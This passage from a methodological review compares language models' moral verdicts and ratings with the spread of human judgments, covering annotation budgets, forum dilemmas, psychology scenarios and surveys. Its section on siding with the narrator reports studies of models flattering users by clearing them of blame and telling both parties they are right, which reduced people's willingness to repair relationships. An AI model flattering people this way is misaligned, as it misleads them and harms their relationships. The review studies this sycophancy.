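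A bootstrap keeps the sample at its full size. It repeatedly draws new sets of voters, using the observed shares as if they were the true ones, and measures how far each set differs from those shares. This works for any measure and is reasonable with 32 voters. With few voters it underestimates the noise, most obviously on unanimous cases. If all eight voters agreed, every redrawn set will agree too, so the estimated floor is zero. BEST avoids this error by using information from other cases, but it assumes a particular shape for the prior.

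### How far a ceiling can move

The choice of method for estimating reliability makes little difference. *SCRIBE* (2026) calculated ceilings from split halves and from an analysis of variance, and the two agreed to within 0.005. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) made a similar comparison and found agreement to within 0.02.

Ceilings on accuracy are much less stable, as *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows with online comments that people had labelled by emotion. Because people disagree, no classifier can always predict a randomly chosen person's label. The lowest possible error rate on each comment is 1 minus the true share of the most popular label. The paper measures how much estimates of this rate depend on the method and the number of labels. Each comment had only about three labels, which makes the observed share of the most popular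 label much too high. For example, if a population is evenly divided between two labels, the most popular label among three voters has an average share of 0.75, although the true share is 0.5.

With the emotions sorted into seven groups, the observed vote shares implied a minimum error of 26%, while a Bayesian estimator designed for small samples gave a minimum of 39%. The classifier being tested was wrong 39% of the time, so it could improve by up to 13 percentage points by the first estimate and not at all by the second.

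Inoshita also tried removing careless labels, which lowered some estimates and raised others. Across all the methods, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. Inoshita treats a figure above 100% as a warning sign, because it would mean that the classifier had outperformed a perfect predictor. The only claim supported by every check was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

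In simulations with a true minimum error of 26.1%, estimates from the observed shares were 7.2 points too low with three labels per item and 4.4 points too low with five. The small-sample estimator was 6.4 points too high with three labels and 4.0 points too high with five. A method much like BEST, but with a mixture of Dirichlet distributions as its prior, was off by at most 0.3 points, partly because the simulated data came from the kind of mixture it assumes. Even so, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time with three labels and 89% with five.

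The mixture is a sensible choice for moral judgments too, because a single Dirichlet distribution has trouble describing a dataset that contains both near-unanimous and evenly split cases, as most collections of dilemmas do. A two-verdict dataset with 32 voters per case should have much less uncertainty than these emotion labels, but calculating the ceiling in two ways is still worthwhile. If a conclusion holds under only one of the two calculations, the dataset has too few votes to support it.

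### More cases or more voters

With a fixed budget, a researcher can collect a few votes on many cases or many votes on a few. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice by simulation. One artificial model drew its answers from the same distribution as people, and another drew them from a version with 30% noise mixed in. The paper examined how many human votes a statistical test needs to detect that the first model is better.

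The number of votes needed depended on the measure. On comments that people had rated for toxicity, comparing by total variation distance worked with 1,000 votes, with 120 voters per comment. Comparing by agreement with the majority needed 2,500 votes and worked best with one voter per comment. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) give the general advice to add more cases when measuring agreement with the majority and more voters per case when measuring the range of opinion.

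However, a thousand votes cover only eight comments at 120 votes each. That may be enough to rank two simulated models whose faults are the same on every item, but eight dilemmas can't represent the variety of moral dilemmas people face. Each simulated model also gave as many answers as there were voters, so some of the benefit of adding voters may have come from sampling the models more. On the toxicity, safety and offensiveness data, only five to seven voters per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for estimating the size of the difference, rather than just detecting it.

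Small differences take far more votes to detect. For ratings on a scale, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) concluded that even with 1,000 items, a comparison by average error needs at least 25 raters per item. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) proved that the number of samples sufficient to tell two distributions apart grows as the inverse of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance used earlier). On that scaling, telling people's 60 to 40 split from model C's 50 to 50 takes about 19 times as many votes as telling it from model A's 95 to 5.

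These simulations also assumed every vote was independent. In practice, the same people often judge many cases, and a lenient voter shifts the results for all those cases in the same direction. Pandita, Welty and colleagues allowed for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by resampling whole people instead of single votes. On chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 when the measure was average error. On the toxicity data, where groups of people had rated batches of comments, the smallest adequate budget doubled for some measures and rose fivefold for others.

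Other researchers favour more cases over more votes on each case. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of translation systems were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how a panel will divide, tested 15 budgets and found that spreading each one over more items always worked better than concentrating it on fewer. On one set of emotion labels, the first extra vote on an item improved predictions by 0.58 nats and the next by only 0.22.

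The disagreement mostly disappears once random error is separated from bias. Random error in an average shrinks as either cases or voters increase, and cases usually help more, because they also average out the differences between stories. But a perfect model's distance of 0.14 with eight voters is a bias, and it stays at 0.14 with a million cases. Only more voters per case reduce it. The table compares three ways to spend 8,000 votes. It assumes that the model's true lean varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that cases are near an even split:

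| Plan | Perfect model's average distance | Even splits that look like 75% consensus or more | Margin of error on average lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, 8 voters each | 0.14 | 29% | ±0.017 |
| 250 cases, 32 voters each | 0.07 | 0.7% | ±0.027 |
| 80 cases, 100 voters each | 0.04 | Almost none | ±0.045 |

Chance errors in the votes cancel out when the lean is averaged across cases, so the plan with the most cases estimates the average lean best. It is the worst plan for measuring distance and for sorting cases by consensus.

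### A rule for planning a study

1. **Choose the result that matters most.** If it is only whether a model is more lenient than people overall, eight voters per case are enough, and the money should go on more cases. If it is distance, or overconfidence at different levels of consensus, go to step 2.
2. **Set the number of voters.** Decide on the smallest gap worth detecting, d, and collect at least 1.4/d² votes per case. This keeps a perfect model's expected distance below about a third of d. A gap of 0.20 needs about 36 voters, and a gap of 0.10 about 144. To make a claim about a single case, 100 voters give a margin of error of about 10 points either way.
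3. **Set the number of cases.** With 36 voters each and the variation assumed in the table, about 200 cases give an average lean to within 0.03. Each band of consensus needs its own 200, so a study with two bands needs 400 cases and about 14,400 votes, and one with five bands needs 36,000.
4. **Choose contested cases with separate votes.** A small first round of voting can identify candidates, but those votes shouldn't count towards the score.
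5. **Spread the work among many people.** Record which votes came from the same person, and resample whole people when calculating margins of error.
6. **Sample the model several times more often than people vote.** Its noise is then negligible.
7. **Simulate a perfect model before collecting anything.** Invent true shares for each case, draw the planned number of votes, and run the full analysis. If the perfect model appears to have a fault, the real one will too, so change the plan.

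If the budget can't cover 36 votes on every case, a reasonable compromise is to collect about ten votes on each of 500 cases, to estimate the average lean, and to bring a random 50 of them up to 100 votes each, to measure the spread. That takes 9,500 votes.

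## Results on everyday personal dilemmas

The Moral Dilemma Dataset offers the most direct evidence on how well models match the spread of people's verdicts about everyday conflicts. Russo and colleagues showed ten models its 1,618 retold forum posts and asked whether the main actor's behaviour was acceptable. They put each dilemma to each model as many times as people had voted on it, 32 on average, and required a short reason with every verdict. A model's score is the gap between its share of "acceptable" answers and the voters' share, averaged over the dilemmas.

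The researchers also tried to get more varied answers by using persona prompts and by pooling the ten models. Some persona prompts gave the model an age and gender drawn from those that forum members had disclosed. Others gave scores for age, gender and political leaning, which the researchers inferred from where else on Reddit the commenters posted.

| Source of the verdicts | Average gap, temperature 0 | Average gap, temperature 1 |
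|---|---|---|
| Pool of all ten models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Personas inferred from posting history | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Personas with a disclosed age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
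| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

In their text, Russo and colleagues put the GPT models at 0.25 and the Claude models at 0.28. The individual scores average 0.24 and 0.30. The pool came first, but only 0.01 ahead of o1. Personas did worse than the OpenAI models did without them, so giving a model the voters' age and gender doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap. (It's a weak test of whether demographics matter, since a model's answers often barely change with the persona.)

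### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

The main finding is that models match people when people agree, and that the match "deteriorates sharply" when they don't. When consensus was lowest (0.5 to 0.6), the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the pool. But a predictor that always gives the majority verdict would decline even more steeply, with a gap of about 0.05 when consensus is 0.9 to 1.0 and about 0.45 when it is 0.5 to 0.6.

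The five bands are equal in size, so the overall averages also imply an average for the other four:

| | Consensus 0.5–0.6 | Other four bands | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Pool | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Always the majority verdict | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always 50/50 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Perfect model (32 votes, 32 answers) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

(The last three rows assume that the printed limits of the bands are right and that cases average out to the middle of their band.)

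The GPT models did better than the majority predictor on the most contested cases and slightly worse than it on the rest. So the rise in the gap isn't evidence that contested cases are especially hard for models.

Most of the 0.34 gap on contested cases does come from the models, though, since chance accounts for at most about 0.10 of it. A model that is 0.34 away from a 55 to 45 split gives the majority verdict 89% of the time or the minority verdict 79% of the time. The models were far more one-sided than the voters, but they can't have been completely one-sided on every contested case, or the gap would have been at least 0.45.

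Seven of the ten models were further from the voters, on average, than the better of two crude rules, the majority predictor and the 50/50 predictor. On any two-verdict dataset, the average gaps of these two predictors add up to 0.5, so the smaller one is always 0.25 or less. The seven models' average gaps were all above 0.25. This result holds even if the printed band limits are wrong.

The scores at temperature 0 suggest that part of the mismatch came from models siding with the minority, and not only from a lack of variety in their answers. A model at that setting gives nearly the same answer every time, so its average gap would be about 0.25 if it always sided with the majority. Anything above that comes from siding with the minority. If these mistakes were spread evenly over the bands, o1's 0.29 would mean siding with the minority on about 8% of dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.41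 would mean about 32%. The percentages would be higher if the mistakes were mostly on contested cases, as seems likely.

Some of it may also come from the third-person retellings, which only the models read. In an experiment in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a program retold forum posts in the third person. Two reviewers checked 100 posts altered in various ways and agreed that all kept the core conflict. Yet GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B changed 27% of their verdicts when they read the third-person versions, compared with about 8% when the posts were unaltered.

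### Consistent models that disagree with each other

A pool of models can match a divided public better than its individual models do if each model strongly favors one verdict but the models often disagree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, found this pattern in an earlier generation of models. They gave seven models 10,826 original posts from the same forum to judge using the forum's five verdicts, and collected 476,183 human verdicts from the comments.

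In one post, the narrator's sister has social anxiety and asks the narrator to go into a shop and buy her an emergency contraceptive. The narrator tells her to do it herself. The top comment blamed the narrator, pointing out how much the sister had at stake. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B also blamed the narrator, while Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison sided with the narrator. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B blamed nobody, and Gemma 7B blamed both siblings.

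The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Six of the models judged every post three times, and GPT-4 judged them twice:

| Model | Agreement with itself | Sided with the narrator | Blamed the narrator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 | 87% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 75% | 13% |
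| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 8% | 6% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 55% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 61% | 15% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 | 1% | 79% |
| Top comment on the forum | – | 76% | 17% |

Agreement between models was much lower. It was 0.31 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 0.13 between GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku, and negative between Llama 2 or Mistral and every other model. Mistral blamed both parties or neither in three quarters of cases, apparently because it interpreted the forum's crude label literally and assessed whether anyone deserved it.

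GPT-4's overall verdict shares were close to the forum's, but its case-by-case agreement with the top comments was only 0.34, which was still the highest of the seven models. A model can therefore blame about as many narrators as the forum does while often disagreeing with it about which ones are to blame.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen then treated the seven models as a panel. The more models chose a verdict, the larger the share of commenters who had also chosen it, with the steepest rise between three and five models. For the larger models, repeated verdicts from a single model showed a similar trend. The researchers conclude that the panel approximates the forum's consensus. This is right in the sense that the panel can help rank posts by how people voted, but four votes in seven don't predict a 57% share of commenters. Llama 2 sided with the narrator in only 1% of cases and Mistral in 8%,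 so the panel could almost never be unanimous in the narrator's favour, however clear the case.

The newer models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* were closer to each other, though still more consistent with themselves.

### The reasons people and models give

Two people can reach the same verdict on the brother's case for different reasons, such as duty to one's children or the narrator's right to decide how to spend the money. Russo and colleagues compared the values in the models' reasons with those in the voters' comments. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' value mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

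Within a single dilemma, the difference was smaller. The entropy of the values mentioned, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. With a list of 60 values, these scores are equivalent to using about 7 values equally often for models and 10 for people. Much of the difference therefore comes from people's reasons changing more from one dilemma to the next than the models' do.

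These figures depend on the list of values. To make the list, the researchers used a language model built to identify values in text, which found 3,783 distinct expressions in the reasons, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". They converted each expression into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program sorted the expressions into 73 groups. GPT-4o-mini named and tidied the groups. Five research assistants then merged, split and corrected the groups, and four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

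The groups were poorly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.09 (scores near 0 indicate overlapping groups, and scores near 1 indicate well-separated ones). The boundaries must therefore have depended a lot on GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the ten models under test, and on the assistants, who were told the task would take an estimated 30 to 45 minutes. Four people sorting thousands of expressions independently would be very unlikely to end up with the same list, so they may have mostly kept GPT-4o-mini's draft.

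Broad categories can make answers look repetitive. If the list had split autonomy into control over one's money, time and body, the models' top ten categories would have covered a smaller share of their mentions.

The published list also has errors. It contains 59 values instead of 60 and omits honesty, which is in the top ten for both people and models. It also omits four of the ten values that Russo and colleagues say models underuse (protection, prosperity, emotionality and self-care). The most underused value is inclusivity, which people reportedly mention 41% more often than models do. This figure can't compare shares of mentions. Values outside the models' top ten make up 18.4% of models' mentions and well over half of people's, so the most underused value must have a share at least three times as large among people. The 41% may compare raw counts, which also depend on how many values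 each reason mentions.

For each dilemma, many people commented freely on the original post, while each model wrote dozens of short explanations in a fixed format, all based on the same summary. These differences alone can be expected to make the models' reasons somewhat less varied. A fairer test would give people the summaries and ask them for one-sentence reasons.

Other studies also find that people and models reason differently, but the details vary. Sachdeva and van Nuenen trained classifiers to detect six broad themes, and found that models appealed more to fairness and less to feelings than the forum's commenters did. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares verdicts and reasons on 500 items in five areas of ethics. Models often agreed with the human majority but gave different weight to grounds such as harm, promise-keeping and whether an excuse was relevant. It is fairly safe to conclude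 that matching verdicts don't imply matching reasons, but much less certain how much narrower the models' reasons are.

### Siding with the narrator

A model that flatters its user will tend to clear the narrator of blame. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 2,000 posts where the top comment blamed the narrator. The models cleared the narrator in 42% of cases on average, with a range of 18% to 65%. In one post, the narrator found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top comment said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o sided with the narrator and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

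A model that matches the vote perfectly will still sometimes clear a narrator whom most voters blame. If 70% of voters blame the narrator, it will clear the narrator 30% of the time. If 70% side with the narrator, it will blame the narrator just as often. A difference between these two error rates is therefore better evidence of favouritism than the first rate alone.

Li and colleagues left out contested posts and took the majority verdict of five models (DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). By majority, the models still cleared 36.0% of the narrators whom the forum had blamed, but blamed only 9.9% of those it had cleared. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not share this bias toward clearing narrators. It agreed with the forum on 74% of the posts where the forum blamed the narrator and 75% of the others, while o4-mini agreed on 51% and 89%.

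*ELEPHANT*, a later version of Cheng and colleagues' study with 11 models, presents the same conflict from each party's side, so its test doesn't depend on the forum being right. The models told both parties that they weren't wrong in 48% of cases.

How much models favour the narrator also depends on what the user asks for. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four models judged posts sampled to include many different verdicts. When the prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation, they blamed only the narrator in 38% of cases. When they received only the story, the figure was 9%, partly because they often gave advice without a verdict. Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel probably don't tell it to choose from a list of verdicts, so tests that include this instruction may understate how lenient chatbots are in ordinary use.

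Adding a sentence like "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, so they weren't simply deferring to the narrator's opinion.

This kind of favouritism can affect what people do next. In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) found that even a single interaction with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair their relationships.

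### Translated posts and newer models

Li and colleagues also gave their five models Chinese translations of the same posts. On posts where the forum blamed the narrator, DeepSeek R1's and Qwen 3's rates of blame fell by more than 20%, while Claude's verdicts were stable. DeepSeek R1 produced the translations, so some of the change may come from how it softened or rephrased the stories. The study also has no votes from Chinese readers. If they are more forgiving than the forum, the shift could bring the models' verdicts closer to those of the people who use them in Chinese.

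The models Russo and colleagues tested all date from early 2025 or before. Two studies from late 2026 cover newer models, but neither compares how the models' verdicts split on each case with how people's verdicts split.

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 forum posts on which at least 70% of voters agreed. GPT-5 mini blamed the narrator in 18% of cases, Qwen-32B in 25%, Llama 3.1 70B in 8% and a small model derived from DeepSeek R1 in 4%. The forum's voters appear to have blamed the narrator in a little under 20% of cases, so only the Llama and DeepSeek-derived models look clearly lenient overall.

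When the researchers asked each model for five verdicts on the same text, 90% to 99% of its answers matched its most common one. Human consensus on these posts averaged about 88%. The models' verdicts on clear cases were therefore only somewhat more concentrated than people's, although a sample of only five answers tends to exaggerate a model's consistency.

The main experiment changed only the gender of the people in each story. This altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, though some of these would have changed anyway if the models had judged the original story again. But making the other party a woman multiplied the odds that a model would blame the narrator by 2.7 (Qwen-32B) to 9.2 (GPT-5 mini). It is unknown whether this moves the models' verdicts away from people's, because nobody voted on the altered stories and people may have the same bias.

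Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 conflicts, each told from both sides. They used both the consumer apps and the APIs, the interfaces that developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek cleared both parties of fault in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but only 43.0% in the app, while ChatGPT cleared both 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Clearing both parties isn't always a contradiction, because the prompt allowed only two verdicts and this was the only way to judge that neither party was at fault. But that applies equally to the app and the API, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. A researcher who measures a model's verdicts through an API may therefore get a different distribution from the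 one its ordinary users see.

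## Results on rated scenarios and attitude surveys

Forum voters mostly choose between two verdicts. Psychologists more often ask people to rate an act on a scale, and surveys ask how strongly people agree with a statement. In these studies, a model can match the side most people take but still be badly wrong about how strong their judgments are or how much they vary.

### Early models that gave one answer

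Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times each at temperature 1. In six of them, the answer to a key question was the same in at least 99% of runs, which left too little variation for the planned analysis. One of these questions was whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. Of 6,842 people who had answered it, 17% said yes. GPT-3.5's answer was no in all 1,030 runs, and also in all 982 runs in which the prompt described a person with a random mix of characteristics such as age, race and religion.

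An answer that never varies isn't necessarily a settled opinion. Asked about its politics, GPT-3.5 called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it called itself strongly liberal in 99.3%. Both times it had picked the last option on the list. (The trolley answer survived the same reversal.)

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B, using high temperatures to encourage variety. GPT-4's answers were the closest to people's, but the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less.

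Low variance inflates effect sizes because researchers often calculate them by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. If a model reproduces the difference exactly but has a third of the human standard deviation, its effect size is three times the human one. In one of the studies that Park and colleagues repeated with GPT-3.5, people thought an expensive scarf was a more generous gift than a cheap coat. The effect size was 0.78 for people and 9.25 for GPT-3.5.

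### What a high correlation can hide

Many studies compare a model's ratings only with people's average ratings, and they often find very high correlations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard in which 940 people and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rated 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's on 52 of the situations. The models rated good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower.

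The two models also used only nine and 16 distinct scores, while the human averages took 57 different values. That comparison is a little unfair, because an average over many people can be almost any decimal, even if each person gives a whole number.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to rate 30 acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's averages (0.99) but were more extreme. They were typically 3.8 points from neutral, almost at the ends of the scale, compared with 2.9 points for people's averages. For copying a classmate's answers in an exam, the average rating was −2.24 among people and −3.80 for the model.

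A correlation of 0.99 was also easy to get. Sixteen of the acts were good deeds, with average human ratings close to 3, and the other 14 were bad deeds, with averages close to −2.7. A predictor that gave every good deed one rating and every bad deed another would have had the same correlation. The figure therefore shows little more than that GPT-4o-mini could tell good deeds from bad ones.

### Ratings of 144 scenarios

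Dillion and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of spreads. They recruited 727 people, representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate scenarios on the same scale. Seventy-two scenarios came from earlier research, and the other 72 were new versions that changed how much help or harm someone caused, how vulnerable the affected person was, or whether the act was intentional.

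For average ratings, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people (0.97) and GPT-3.5 the lowest (0.93). But Qwen-3-32B's ratings were numerically closer to people's than GPT-5's were. Its mean squared error was 0.57, a typical error of about 0.75 points, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5, a typical error of about 1 point.

Some error is unavoidable because the human averages come from a sample. When Dillion and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the halves' average ratings of a scenario typically differed by 0.23 points. The difference was statistically significant in all 1,000 random splits, so they caution that a significant gap between a model and people needn't be a meaningful one. They are right about the test, which almost always gives a significant result because absolute gaps are never negative and their average is therefore bound to be above zero. However, a perfect predictor's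 expected error is only about half the gap between two halves, or 0.12 points here, so most of GPT-5's error comes from the model rather than from sampling.

To recover the whole spread of ratings, Dillion and colleagues tried five methods:

- **Repeated sampling:** ask for a rating 500 times.
- **Stated proportions:** ask what share of people would choose each of the nine ratings.
- **Mean and standard deviation:** ask for estimates of both and draw a bell curve from them, cut off at the ends of the scale.
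- **Expanded description:** also ask how lopsided the ratings would be, how heavy their tails, and whether they would have two peaks.
- **Blend:** average the stated proportions with the bell curve.

The first four columns of figures give the average total variation distance from people's ratings. The last gives the earth mover's distance, in scale points, averaged over the four models:

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | Qwen-3-32B | Earth mover's distance |
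|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| Stated proportions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.32 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Expanded description | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Blend | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Repeated sampling had the largest total variation distance of any method for every model. Stated proportions worked well for GPT-5 but not for GPT-3.5 or Qwen, whose percentages had a larger earth mover's distance than their repeated ratings. Qwen also gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Asking for a mean and a standard deviation was safer for weaker models, perhaps because two numbers leave less room for error than nine. Asking for the expanded description instead increased the total variation distance for all four models, although it reduced Qwen's earth mover's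 distance from 1.02 to 0.86.

Dillion and colleagues don't report how simple predictors would have done, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose people's ratings form a bell curve in the middle of the scale with a standard deviation of 1.35, about the average in the study. An even split over the nine ratings would be 0.41 away from that distribution, and always giving the most common rating would be 0.70 away. If the ratings bunch up at one end of the scale, the even split would be further away and the most common rating closer. GPT-5's distance of 0.27 is smaller than both, while repeated sampling may do no better than an even split. The split-half figure implies about 90 ratings per scenario, so even a perfect predictor would be about 0.1 away from the observed ratings.

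The comparison also favours the other methods, because they asked how people would rate the scenario, while the repeated prompt asked for the model's own judgment.

### Knowing where people disagree

A model that can't predict the exact spread might still identify the scenarios that divide people. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.53 with the real figures, accounting for about 28% of the variation between scenarios. The correlations were 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. With 90 raters, the real figures are somewhat noisy, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1. Still, GPT-5's estimates are better suited to choosing which scenarios to test on people than to replacing the test.

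Dillion and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in its moral rating. GPT-5 tended to be less confident when people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.44. But its confidence was almost unrelated to how far its rating was from people's average (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini's ratings were slightly further off when it was more confident. These results count less against the models because they were asked about confidence in their own ratings, not in predictions of people's. When GPT-5 was more confident, its stated proportions tended to fit better, with a correlation of −0.39 between confidence and total variation distance.

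### The dispute over reworded scenarios

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models matched people's ratings so well because the scenarios resembled text in the models' training data. They rewrote their 30 acts, changing few words but much of the meaning, and had 374 people in the United States rate either the originals or the new versions. In one case they changed a single letter, so that someone cut off a local elder's beard to "shave" him instead of "shame" him.

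People's ratings changed more than the models' did when the wording changed. Their average rating of the beard-cutting went from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. When the campaign was to release "rightfully" instead of "wrongfully" convicted prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 3.81. Over all 30 acts, the average change was 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models' correlations with people fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 on the originals to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new versions. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than Llama itself.

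The rewording also made people disagree more, but the models' answers did not reflect this. The average standard deviation of people's ratings rose from 1.58 to 2.23. GPT-4o-mini's average standard deviation on the reworded acts was 0.24, although that is based on only ten answers per act.

Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the new versions were too strange to be a fair test. Besides the rescued tree, one involved closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. They asked new participants how confusing the scenarios were, and average confusion ratings were 2.70 for the reworded acts, 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for their own new scenarios. People may interpret a confusing scenario in different ways, which makes their average rating an unstable benchmark.

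They then tested four models on both versions and found that the models were 1.08 points further from people on the reworded acts. Adjusting for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63, which was still statistically significant. Adjusting for the spread of people's ratings as well reduced it to 0.44, which wasn't. But the confidence interval for 0.44 runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap or with the full original gap. The second adjustment is also questionable because, if models do worse when people disagree, adjusting for disagreement hides part of the failure, as Dillion and colleagues partly acknowledge.

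Confusion is a good explanation for the mosquito, but a poor one for the prisoners or the beard, which are easy to understand if one reads every word. Some people may not have done so, since human ratings of the prisoner campaign had a standard deviation of 2.93, the largest in the study. The models did almost as well on Dillion and colleagues' own new scenarios as on the originals, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95, but this doesn't settle the question because those scenarios weren't designed to look nearly identical to familiar ones.

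Most likely, odd scenarios inflated the gap and some models, particularly GPT-4o-mini, also missed small changes that reversed the meaning. It is unclear whether newer models do this, because Dillion and colleagues combined GPT-5's errors on these scenarios with those of three other models. A better test would use sensible scenarios that differ by one or two words.

### Family values in 32 countries

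Dillion and colleagues also used 38 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which interviews at least 1,000 people in each country. The data came out in August 2025, after the two models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, were trained. But the models could have learned from earlier rounds, since this was the survey's fifth round on the topic.

Here the repeated prompt did ask the model to answer as a randomly selected participant, so the comparison between methods is fairer. These are the total variation distances from the pooled answers of all 32 countries, on the 36 questions with fixed options:

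| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Personas based on real participants | – | 0.37 |
| Expanded description | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Blend | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Stated proportions | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Repeated sampling was again the worst by a wide margin. Personas helped, but asking Llama for percentages worked better. The personas also matched individual participants poorly, with a correlation of only 0.28 between a persona's answers and those of the participant it was based on.

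GPT-4.1's predicted averages on the survey questions correlated at only 0.68 with the real ones, well below GPT-5's 0.97 on the moral scenarios, yet its stated proportions were closer to the real ones. The lower correlation may be partly because average opinions on family life vary less from question to question than ratings of rescues and assaults do. The survey questions also mostly have fewer options, which tends to make the distances between stated and real proportions smaller.

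Predictions for single countries were less accurate. GPT-4.1's total variation distance ranged from 0.15 for India to 0.32 for Taiwan, using the method with the lowest earth mover's distance in each country. With at least 1,000 respondents per country, sampling error accounts for only about 0.02 of the distance. The models' confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy. On the pooled questions, Llama was closer to the real average when it was more confident, but GPT-4.1 was further from it when it was more confident.

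### Disagreement between countries and within them

A model can match the pooled answers and still be wrong about every country. Suppose two countries of equal size vote on whether divorce is acceptable. If 90% say yes in one and 10% in the other, the pooled vote is 50 to 50. It is also 50 to 50 if both countries are evenly split. The variances show the difference:

total variance = average variance within countries + variance of the country averages

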